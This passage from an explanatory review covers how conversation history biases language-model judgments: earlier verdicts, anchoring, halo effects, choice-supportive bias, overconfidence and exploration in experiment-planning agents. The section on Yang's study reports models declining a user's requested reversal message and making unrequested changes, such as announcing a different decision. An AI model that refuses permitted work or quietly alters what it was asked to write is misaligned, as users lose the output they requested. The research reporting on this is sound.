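To check whether any long conversation would shift the next verdict, Sid-Ali replaced the earlier verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. On the code items, this trivia had a much smaller effect than balanced verdicts in both models. GPT-4.1 Nano's shift fell from 30 points to 5, small enough to be chance. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 45 to 18, so unrelated text still affected it.

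The large effect of balanced histories also weakens one of Sid-Ali's conclusions. In another test, on two models, five turns leaning towards "no" were placed at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced conversation of 50 turns. The shift was between 36 and 39 points in each case, and Sid-Ali concluded that five biased turns are enough to cause it, wherever they appear. But an entirely balanced history of the same length shifted the same models by an average of 37.5 points on the same items, so the five biased turns may have added nothing.

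### The direction of the AMEL result

Sid-Ali writes that histories push models towards "no". The study's own formula implies the opposite. It defines the bias score as

P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | fresh context)

where the target answer is "no" for mostly "no" and balanced histories, and "yes" for mostly "yes" histories. The average scores are −0.113 for mostly "no" histories, −0.101 for balanced ones and +0.053 for mostly "yes" ones. The two negative scores mean fewer "no" answers, and the positive score means more "yes" answers. By this formula, all three kinds of history push models towards "yes".

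Several of the detailed results fit the formula better than they fit the written conclusion. Sid-Ali measured the probability of "Yes" in two models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose in both after either kind of slanted history. GPT-4.1 Nano also rejected five borderline comments ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but accepted them every time after a mostly negative history. On code, the two models started with average "Yes" probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14, so shifts of 30 and 45 points can hardly be decreases.

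This is good evidence about two models on one task, but it doesn't establish the direction for all twelve. The revised study, which added DeepSeek V4 Flash, still contains both the formula and the conflicting conclusion. The project's public repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, lists the raw responses, so other researchers could recalculate the scores.

The study's formula and its written conclusion give opposite directions for the effect of earlier verdicts. If the formula is right, models said "yes" more often after a mostly "no" history than after a mostly "yes" one, so between the two histories, their verdicts shifted away from the earlier ones. If the written conclusion is right, their verdicts shifted towards the earlier ones. Until someone resolves this conflict, only the size of the changes is safe to use.

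### Assimilation and contrast

In psychology, assimilation is a shift in judgment towards what came before, and contrast is a shift away from it. A history of judged items can produce both at once because it contains the items and their verdicts. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the two effects by changing either the items or the verdicts and keeping the other fixed.

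The researchers had models decide refund, warranty and claim requests under a written policy. In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. The researchers then showed it three weaker versions of the complaint, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. The model's decisions assimilated to the verdicts on these cases. It never approved the guest's request when they were marked "deny", and approved it all six times when the same cases were marked "approve".

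The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When shown three weak complaints without verdicts, DeepSeek again approved the request six times out of six. When shown three strong complaints, including one about a winter stay with no hot water at all, it denied the request every time. This is a contrast effect, because ten minutes of hot water seemed like a minor inconvenience next to the strong complaints.

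Yao and colleagues repeated the test on 65 requests chosen because they were hard for DeepSeek to decide. The table shows the change in approval rate in percentage points.

| Model | Verdicts on past cases changed from "deny" to "approve" | Weak past cases replaced by strong ones, no verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
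| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

All seven models showed contrast. Only four clearly followed the earlier verdicts, and the results for the other three, Opus, Terra and Sol, could be due to chance. Individual decisions can change even when the average effect is near zero. With a second set of past cases, "approve" verdicts raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

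The effect of earlier verdicts also depends on how closely the earlier cases resemble the new one. When DeepSeek saw cases modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts fell to 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. The contrast effect was still 16.7 points. A judge working through a list mostly sees items that differ from one another, so contrast may often be the stronger effect. This would fit the results for search passages and research proposals, but the comparison of similar and dissimilar cases covers only one model.

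It made little difference where the verdicts appeared. In a version with fictional policies, they moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 41 to 46 points whether they came from a user, a tool or the model's own earlier message. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5. On the public policies, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, and an instruction not to rely on them reduced it to 29.1.

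Contrast with earlier cases isn't always a mistake, because strong past cases might help a model notice which facts a new request lacks. They might instead raise its standard for approval, and Yao and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The written policy doesn't change between requests, so whether this guest gets a refund should not depend on another guest having gone a winter without hot water.

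The past cases also made some decisions worse, judged by the consensus of three human annotators. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with that consensus in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often whenever it saw cases without verdicts. Even correctly labelled cases chosen by keyword search lowered agreement by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus. Most of these requests were close calls that the policy did not directly settle, so the consensus is a reasonable but not definitive guide to the right answer.

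### From one rating to the next on the same item

Carry-over can also occur when a model rates several qualities of one item. A teacher who has just given an essay a high mark for organisation may mark its grammar more generously, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between marks for different traits in 12 models that scored essays. After statistical adjustment, the correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

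Human raters' marks were at least as strongly correlated. On the first set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the typical model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, it was 0.37 for the typical model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. These correlations don't show that one mark influenced the next, because an essay can be good in several ways at once and the adjustment may not remove all of that effect.

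Comparing joint ratings with separate ones is a more direct test. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that checking several criteria together made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5 3B became more lenient, passing more criteria whether or not the answer met them. The size of the shift in its verdicts also depended on a criterion's position in the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has models judge one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid halo effects. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a previous score for the same item can also bias a new one.

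### When it makes sense to judge items together

A judge sometimes needs to see other items to calibrate its ratings. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts in separate prompts, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or all together. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if ρ is close to 0, all gains get nearly the same rating.

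| How the model rated the amounts | ρ |
|---|---|
| Each amount alone | about 0.16–0.20 |
| One after another, earlier ratings in view | about 0.34–0.56 |
| All together | about 0.87–0.98 |

At a ρ of 0.2, doubling a win raises its rating by only 15%. When models saw one amount at a time, they often rated even small wins near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate larger wins higher. Letting models compare amounts spread the ratings out. This is useful if the ratings are meant to show how the amounts compare, but it may not make them better predictions of how people feel, since human feelings don't grow in direct proportion to money.

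Showing a model its earlier ratings also made separate runs differ from one another. In some runs, the ratings rose steadily with the amount, and in others they jumped almost immediately to their maximum. When the model rated all the amounts together, the runs were much more alike. One plausible explanation is path dependence, where the first few ratings set a scale that the model then keeps to.

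*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models judged more reliably when they considered items together, and uses this approach to locate the first error in worked solutions. It also reports that the model's combined score could be far too high when the labels placed the first error at the same position in every solution, wherever the errors really were. A label becomes more probable after it has appeared several times, so wrong labels can score highly because they are all the same.

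Other items should affect a verdict only when the standard is relative. If a funder can support only five of 30 proposals, a proposal's chances should depend on the other 29, but if a policy entitles a guest to a refund, other guests' complaints should not matter. Even under a relative standard, the order of the list should not affect the result. It did for Li and Ding's judges, because a proposal's chances depended on which proposal came just before it.

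The same distinction applies to the agent interviewing an engineer. A question's score should not fall just because the agent scored an excellent question right before it. This contrast effect depends on what came before each candidate question, so it can change the ranking. If the agent stops when no question scores above a fixed threshold, contrast could also end the interview too soon, because a few excellent questions could push the scores of the remaining good ones below the threshold.

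## Does an early number or choice hold later judgments in place?

Strong items early in a conversation tend to make a model judge later ones less favorably. By contrast, a model's estimates usually move towards a number that appears just before the question, even when the number is irrelevant. Models also tend to stick to their own first answers when they can see them, but some of them drop those answers too easily when another source disagrees.

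### How to measure anchoring

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 for some people and at 65 for others. They asked each person whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one.

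The anchoring index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Here the anchoring index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for people as 0.4 to 0.6.

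A high index is a sign of bias only if the number carries no information about the answer. The wheel's number carried none, but the hints did in an early test on language models, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). Lou and Sun put forecasting questions from a prediction game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 30 times each. One of the 62 questions was about the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then another player's forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. Only 11 of 162 comparisons went against the direction of the hints. Asking the models to reason step by step, ignore the hint or reflect on their answers did not solve the problem, and Lou and Sun recommend supplying hints from several angles instead.

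Some of that movement may be sensible, because another player's forecast is some evidence about the weather, though weak. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates evidence from anchoring by presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Movement towards the random number is anchoring, but a reliable figure may justify a change in the estimate.

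Jhang also uses logarithms in the index, so it compares ratios instead of differences. Suppose the true answer is 120 and the anchors are 80 and 180. If a model estimates 110 after the low anchor and 130 after the high one, its index is ln(130/110) / ln(180/80), or about 0.21.

### Do stronger models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models in two ways. In one, the two-step version, a model first answered a question such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between the two sets of estimates was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4.

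In the other version, an unrelated statement came before the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about a pelican's weight. A question counted as anchored if the statement changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Index, two-step questions | Anchored, two-step questions | Anchored, unrelated number |
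|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The larger models clearly anchored less, though none avoided it entirely. The last column may exaggerate the difference, because the 20% threshold also picks up random variation. A small model whose estimates of the pelican's weight vary widely can meet the threshold even without an anchor.

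Lou and Sun concluded that anchors consistently bias stronger models. This appears to contradict the previous result, but the two results measure different things. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o saw only the first hint, they usually gave the same number in all 30 runs, whereas GPT-3.5's answers varied more. If a model's answers barely vary, even a small shift shows up every time. Stronger models may therefore shift less but more predictably. Lou and Sun's hints also contained some evidence, which a better forecaster might be expected to use.

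### Confidence and output probabilities

An anchor can slightly shift the probabilities a model gives to possible answers without changing the answer it writes. Suppose that after a low anchor, a model gives the answer "30%" a probability of 0.60 and the answer "40%" a probability of 0.40. After a high anchor, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. The most likely answer is still 30%, but the average answer, weighted by probability, has risen from 34% to 34.8%.

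*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated this average for variants of the United Nations question, using each model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100%. The six models were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The high anchor usually raised the average, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. That contribution did not always grow when the estimates rose, so a shift in the answers does not by itself show how a model used the anchor.

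The spread of these probabilities also matters. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of the internal circuits behind anchoring, cites Owusu and Feldman's finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits Sid-Ali's result that earlier verdicts had the most effect on items where a model's answers already varied. An agent looking for new information often has low confidence, since it has little reason to ask about things it is sure of.

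### Does reasoning help?

In Huang and colleagues' results, the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring. But the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o was small, and R1 anchored slightly more often than GPT-4o with unrelated numbers. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*). Reasoning models also differ from other models in size and training, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

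A better test is to turn reasoning on and off in the same model. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and also compared reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen with similar non-reasoning models. The models made managerial decisions by choosing an option on a numbered scale. In all seven models, choices shifted towards the anchor, by 16% of the scale on average, or between one and two steps on a scale with eleven options. Across the six biases Kraishan tested, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model.

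However, the models reasoned only briefly in this test. Haiku was allowed up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) but used only about 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. The test also had only five anchoring questions. The results are good evidence against treating a reasoning mode as a cure for anchoring, but little evidence about agents that think at length. On a different task, Yao and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of earlier verdicts on DeepSeek, but most of the effect remained.

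Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by about a tenth, and with so few questions the drop could be due to chance.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar method on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model gave five estimates in a single answer, with a weight for how likely each estimate was. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker who records birds, and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

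Jhang preregistered 45 tests covering anchoring and four other kinds of judgment. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was harmful. After reading that an event had happened, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the event a lower probability when it had to supply five estimates. No reduction in anchoring exceeded that minimum.

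In later experiments on other tasks, asking the model for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights to average estimates the model had already written changed the same measures by less than 0.07 points. The added error therefore came from what the model wrote when it had to assign weights.

Averaging the five estimates probably does little to reduce anchoring, because it cancels only errors that differ from one estimate to the next, and all five are shifted toward the same anchor. The model also writes the later estimates with the earlier ones in its context, so the first can become an anchor for the rest.

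### Favouring a choice already made

In Huang and colleagues' two-step questions, the history contains both a number and the model's own answer of "Higher" or "Lower", which is a small commitment. People tend to remember and describe their choices too favourably, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

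The first experiment tested memory. Seventeen models chose between pairs of options, each with ten good or bad features, and then matched features to options. Most models matched good features more accurately to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. GPT models were also more likely to assign bad features to the chosen option, so they may have been assigning features of every kind to it rather than favoring it.

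Because the features were still in the context window, a model could avoid such mistakes by reading more carefully. The second experiment did not require memory. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. Another agent saw both candidates and the decision, and explained what the neutral traits meant. For instance, it could interpret a preference for working alone as good focus or as poor teamwork. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

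All 19 models explained the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably on average, and most explained the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. Zhuang and colleagues gave the same task to 284 people, nearly all of whom had a degree or were studying for one. Their average scores were 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the other, a gap of 4.28 points, which was larger than the gap for many of the models.

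The comparison may favour the models, though, because the people were judging their own choices, while the models were told only that a candidate "was chosen" in the standard prompt. When the wording was changed to "was chosen by you", the average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The gap between them grew from 3.9 points to 5.8, larger than the human gap.

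Zhuang and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived control. The agent giving the explanations had not made the decision in either version, so adding the words "by you" was enough to produce the difference. A difference in evidence is an unlikely explanation because the candidates' traits came from the same pool in both versions. An agent's history usually marks its earlier choices as its own, so the "by you" version is closer to normal use.

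### When the first answer is visible

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether language models keep or change a first answer when given new evidence. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Because this adviser was fictitious, the researchers could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The second prompt also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

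Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice.

The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from its output probabilities and compared it with the confidence of an ideal reasoner that combined Gemma's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average difference, which is positive when Gemma had too much confidence in its first answer and negative when it had too little.

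| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

A model can both cling to its answer and overreact to criticism because it makes two separate errors. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, and opposing advice lowered its confidence too much. The drop was 2.58 times the ideal size when the answer was hidden, and still twice the ideal size when the answer was visible, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing it. Advice that agreed had about the right effect.

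Suppose the interviewing agent is 80% confident that the applicant has led a team, and a reference that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The agent's confidence should drop by 17 points to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence drops 2.58 times as far as it should, it falls to about 37% and the agent switches. If the agent can see its first answer, its confidence loses about 34 points but gains 21, which leaves it at about 67%. These figures are rough because they use averages, but they show how the errors can nearly cancel out. Hiding the first answer would remove the 21-point gain but not the overreaction to the reference.

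Gemma's overreaction to the advice was severe. An adviser that is 50% accurate on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss, so a model should ignore it. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma should have switched only when its confidence was below 70%, but the actual threshold was 96%.

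### Why the model's own answer counts for more

A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so it should not raise the model's confidence. An answer from another model could be independent evidence, and would deserve more weight. Gemma instead gave more weight to its own answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told it that the visible answer came from another model, it changed that answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

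Simple copying doesn't explain the result. In another test, Gemma had to pick which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answers in only 8.8%, so it was evidently processing the question again. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model uses its earlier choice as a substitute for the evidence behind it.

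The researchers think the overreaction to criticism may come from training on human feedback, which can reward a model for deferring to others. A general habit of agreeing would not be enough to explain the overreaction, because Gemma gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with it.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related effect in six newer open-weight models, which had up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence. This is a simple check for an agent reviewing its own earlier conclusions, though Gemma's results suggest testing whether the agent then abandons them too easily.

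A model's confidence does not always grow as it builds on its own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence over five turns. Confidence fell by about 3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not change significantly in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On factual and technical questions, confidence started at 98% or above, so it had almost no room to rise.

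Stated confidence is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, and this also held in four reasoning models. In the models without reasoning, a correct answer received a higher rating than an incorrect one only 51% to 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A note in an agent's history that it is "90% sure" may therefore show that the agent is ready to stand by its answer but give little evidence that the answer is true.

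### Refusing to reverse course

These experiments concern how a model judges information. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether a history also affects how a model obeys a request. Over ten rounds, six models discussed with a simulated executive whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the discussion's conclusion, such as an offer to reinstate Alex.

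GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Claude usually held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Without any history, all five models that Yang retested, including these three, wrote the message every time.

The models also sometimes complied only in part. Of their 197 messages, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, most often an apology or a softer tone. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision, while 36 announced something else, such as a pause in plans to go public. Users can miss such changes. In an experiment with 360 people and scripted assistant replies, 75% of those who asked for a cancellation letter and received a suspension letter sent it anyway.

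Yang's results don't show that the models misjudged anything. A good adviser might also question a sudden reversal, and the models had heard the executive's own reasons for the earlier position. In 268 of the 270 runs where the executive asked for their opinion, the models gave one based on the earlier discussion. GPT-5.5 and Claude both did so every time, but GPT-5.5 had written the message first. Two models can take the same view from a history and still differ completely in whether that view overrides an instruction.

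## Do agents that run experiments stay close to what they have already tried?

After each round of experiments, an agent has to decide whether to test something close to its best result so far or something quite different. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that five recent language models stayed closer to their earlier trials than most statistical methods did, even though the models nearly always wrote about exploring. The models also changed their beliefs too much after new results. Hiding the list of earlier trials led them to explore somewhat more, but did not reliably make their choices more successful.

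### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it picks the option that looks best on the evidence so far, and explores when it picks a less certain option to learn about it. The agent interviewing an engineer exploits if it asks a fourth question about databases because the first three produced useful answers, and explores if it tries a new subject. Exploring helps only if the agent can use what it learns, so it is more useful in the first of ten rounds than in the last.

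Researchers often study this trade-off with a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the models had to find the best one. Always pressing the button with the best average so far is risky, because a few unlucky presses can make the best button look bad, and the agent may never press it again. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again.

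Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. GPT-4 succeeded when the prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and the number of presses and average payout for each button in place of the raw list of results. It failed when the same prompt used the raw list. GPT-4's difficulty was therefore at least partly in using its own history.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes two ways in which Google's Gemma 2 models failed to explore. The first was repeating whichever action appeared most often in the history, even when it earned low rewards, which may be a form of imitating earlier responses. Gemma 2 27B avoided this, but it kept choosing the best of the actions it had already tried and left others untested. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews later studies and reports that models that think before answering behaved more like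 people in simple bandit problems, but still struggled to explore in a directed way in more complex ones.

### How Bayesian optimization picks an experiment

A chemist may have thousands of possible experiments to choose from and a budget for only 50. Bayesian optimization is a standard statistical method for choosing which ones to run. It fits a model to the results of a few initial experiments, then uses the model to predict the result of every untested one and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A scoring rule combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one score per experiment. The chemist runs the experiments with the highest scores, adds the results to the data and repeats these steps.

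The scoring rule sets the balance between exploring and exploiting. Suppose experiment A has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 3 points, and experiment B has a predicted yield of 60% with an uncertainty of 10 points. A greedy rule uses only the prediction, so it picks A. The upper confidence bound rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. With the multiple of two that Akke and colleagues used, A scores 76 and B scores 80, so the rule picks B. Even if B's yield is low, the result improves the predictions for similar experiments.

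Akke and colleagues had language models choose the experiments instead. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 397B and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets of existing results, covering proteins, peptides, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials and catalysts. When a model chose an experiment, a program looked up its result in the dataset. In each campaign, the model chose a total of 30 to 100 experiments over ten rounds, from a set of 301 to about 159,000 options.

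One dataset covers a reaction with 1,728 possible recipes, each combining a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. The researchers described options like these at three levels of detail. The fullest version gave the real names and chemical properties. Another kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The last hid the chemistry by presenting the options as things like cars, trees and birds.

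The models worked without reasoning, with reasoning, or with reasoning and a statistical tool. The tool suggested candidates using the kind of Bayesian optimization described above. In a fourth set-up, the model had the tool but could not see the raw list of earlier trials. The researchers repeated each main condition 15 times.

They scored performance so that random choice got 0 and the best statistical method for each dataset got 1. Reasoning models averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 with full background information, and between 0.63 and 0.77 with the chemistry hidden (these and later ranges are 95% confidence intervals). Most of the models' success therefore came from using the experimental results, whether or not the chemistry was hidden. On average, the background information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

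### Context-stickiness

Context-stickiness is the tendency to choose new options close to those already listed in the context window. Akke and colleagues measured it by comparing each proposed experiment with the most similar earlier trial:

novelty = components that differ / total components

If the closest earlier recipe has the same base, solvent, temperature and concentration but a different ligand, the novelty is 1/5, or 0.2. Novelty tends to fall as a campaign goes on, because more of the options closely resemble an earlier trial. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the novelty of untested options chosen at random.

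With full background information, reasoning models stayed closer to earlier trials than random choice did, scoring between 0.26 and 0.34 lower. The greedy rule scored about 0.25 lower than random choice, and upper confidence bound about 0.15 lower. In a recipe with five components, a gap of 0.3 means the proposal changes about 1.5 fewer components than a random one would. Of the statistical methods, only directed evolution, which changes a single component of the best trial so far, stayed closer to earlier trials than the reasoning models did. Turning reasoning on brought the models' choices closer to earlier trials.

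Every sensible method returns to promising areas, so a score below random choice is not a fault in itself. It is more telling that the language models stayed closer to their earlier trials than the greedy rule did, even though that rule never looks for uncertain options.

The models usually planned to explore and acted on those plans. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, found exploratory ideas in 92% of the reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. In 94% of cases, the next batch included at least one ingredient or setting from the idea.

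The judge also rated how strongly each trace favoured exploring, from 0 to 1. For reasoning models without the tool, this rating had essentially no correlation with the novelty of the proposed experiments, but a weak positive correlation with the number of previously unused ingredients and settings in the batch.

A model can carry out its plan to try something new and still explore very little. Suppose it decides to try a new ligand and combines it with the base, solvent, temperature and concentration from its best trial. The new recipe differs from that trial in only one of five components. This would explain why stated intent was weakly related to the use of new ingredients and unrelated to overall novelty.

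With the statistical tool, intent and novelty became positively correlated. The tool showed the models where the predictions were uncertain, which they apparently could not work out on their own. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to explore but lack the ability to do it well.

Telling the models to explore made almost no difference. In a separate test, the researchers instructed all five models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty as well as improving results. Novelty changed by no more than about 0.01. When the chemistry was hidden, the models avoided uncertain options slightly less, but their performance did not clearly improve. The researchers tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as to change at least three components, might work better.

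### Removing the raw history

If the list of earlier trials keeps the agent close to what it has already tried, removing the list should lead to more varied choices. The agent without the list could still learn from results, because the tool used all of them to make its predictions. But when the researchers removed the list, they also switched off the tool's filters for including or excluding particular ingredients, because an agent that couldn't see its earlier filters kept applying the same ones.

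They tested each of the two changes alone with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running every combination ten times. The table shows the results with full background information, as differences from the standard agent's results.

| Change | Novelty | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| History removed | +0.03 to +0.06 | −0.09 to 0.00 |
| Filters removed | 0.00 to +0.01 | −0.04 to +0.02 |
| Both removed | +0.04 to +0.06 | −0.06 to +0.02 |

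Nearly all of the increase in novelty came from removing the history. The choices also moved towards uncertain options. Akke and colleagues scored this effect, with zero meaning that uncertainty made no difference to a model's choices and negative scores meaning that the model avoided it. With the chemistry hidden, the standard agent scored between −1.6 and −2.1, and removing both the history and the filters raised the score by 0.5 to 1.4.

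This is good evidence that a visible history affects what these models choose. In Akke and colleagues' results, removing the history reduced the failure but did not eliminate it, although they write that it did. The standard agent's novelty was about 0.3 below that of random choice, and removing the history raised it by about 0.05. That closed roughly a third of the gap between the agent and the upper confidence bound rule. The agent still avoided uncertain options, though less than before.

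Some of the improvement may also have come from the tool. An agent that can't see the earlier results has little reason to reject the tool's suggestions, so its choices may have become more varied because more of them came from the tool's statistical method.

Performance did not reliably improve, and with full background information, removing only the history may have made it slightly worse. Staying close to earlier trials can work well when the best options resemble one another, while a wider search helps when they don't. Removing the history tended to help more on datasets where upper confidence bound had a larger advantage over directed evolution, which is weak evidence for this pattern. The correlation was 0.6, but with only seven datasets, its interval ran from −0.25 to 0.96.

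### Testing whether beliefs change too much

A model could stay close to its earlier trials for two opposite reasons. It might hold on to what it believed before the experiments, which researchers call entrenchment, or it might give too much weight to the first good results. To tell these apart, Akke and colleagues used two tests that don't require knowing the right answer.

The martingale test uses the rule, seen earlier with the two colleagues' references, that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next change of belief. If the agent expects the next experiment to make it more confident, it should already be more confident. It may expect a large change, but the possible increases and decreases have to balance out.

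Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a ligand works and plans a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The chance of a favourable result is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table compares a rational agent with one that forgets its earlier belief and trusts only the latest result, and with one that accepts favourable results but ignores unfavourable ones.

| Agent | Belief after a favourable result | Belief after an unfavourable result | Average belief |
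|---|---|---|---|
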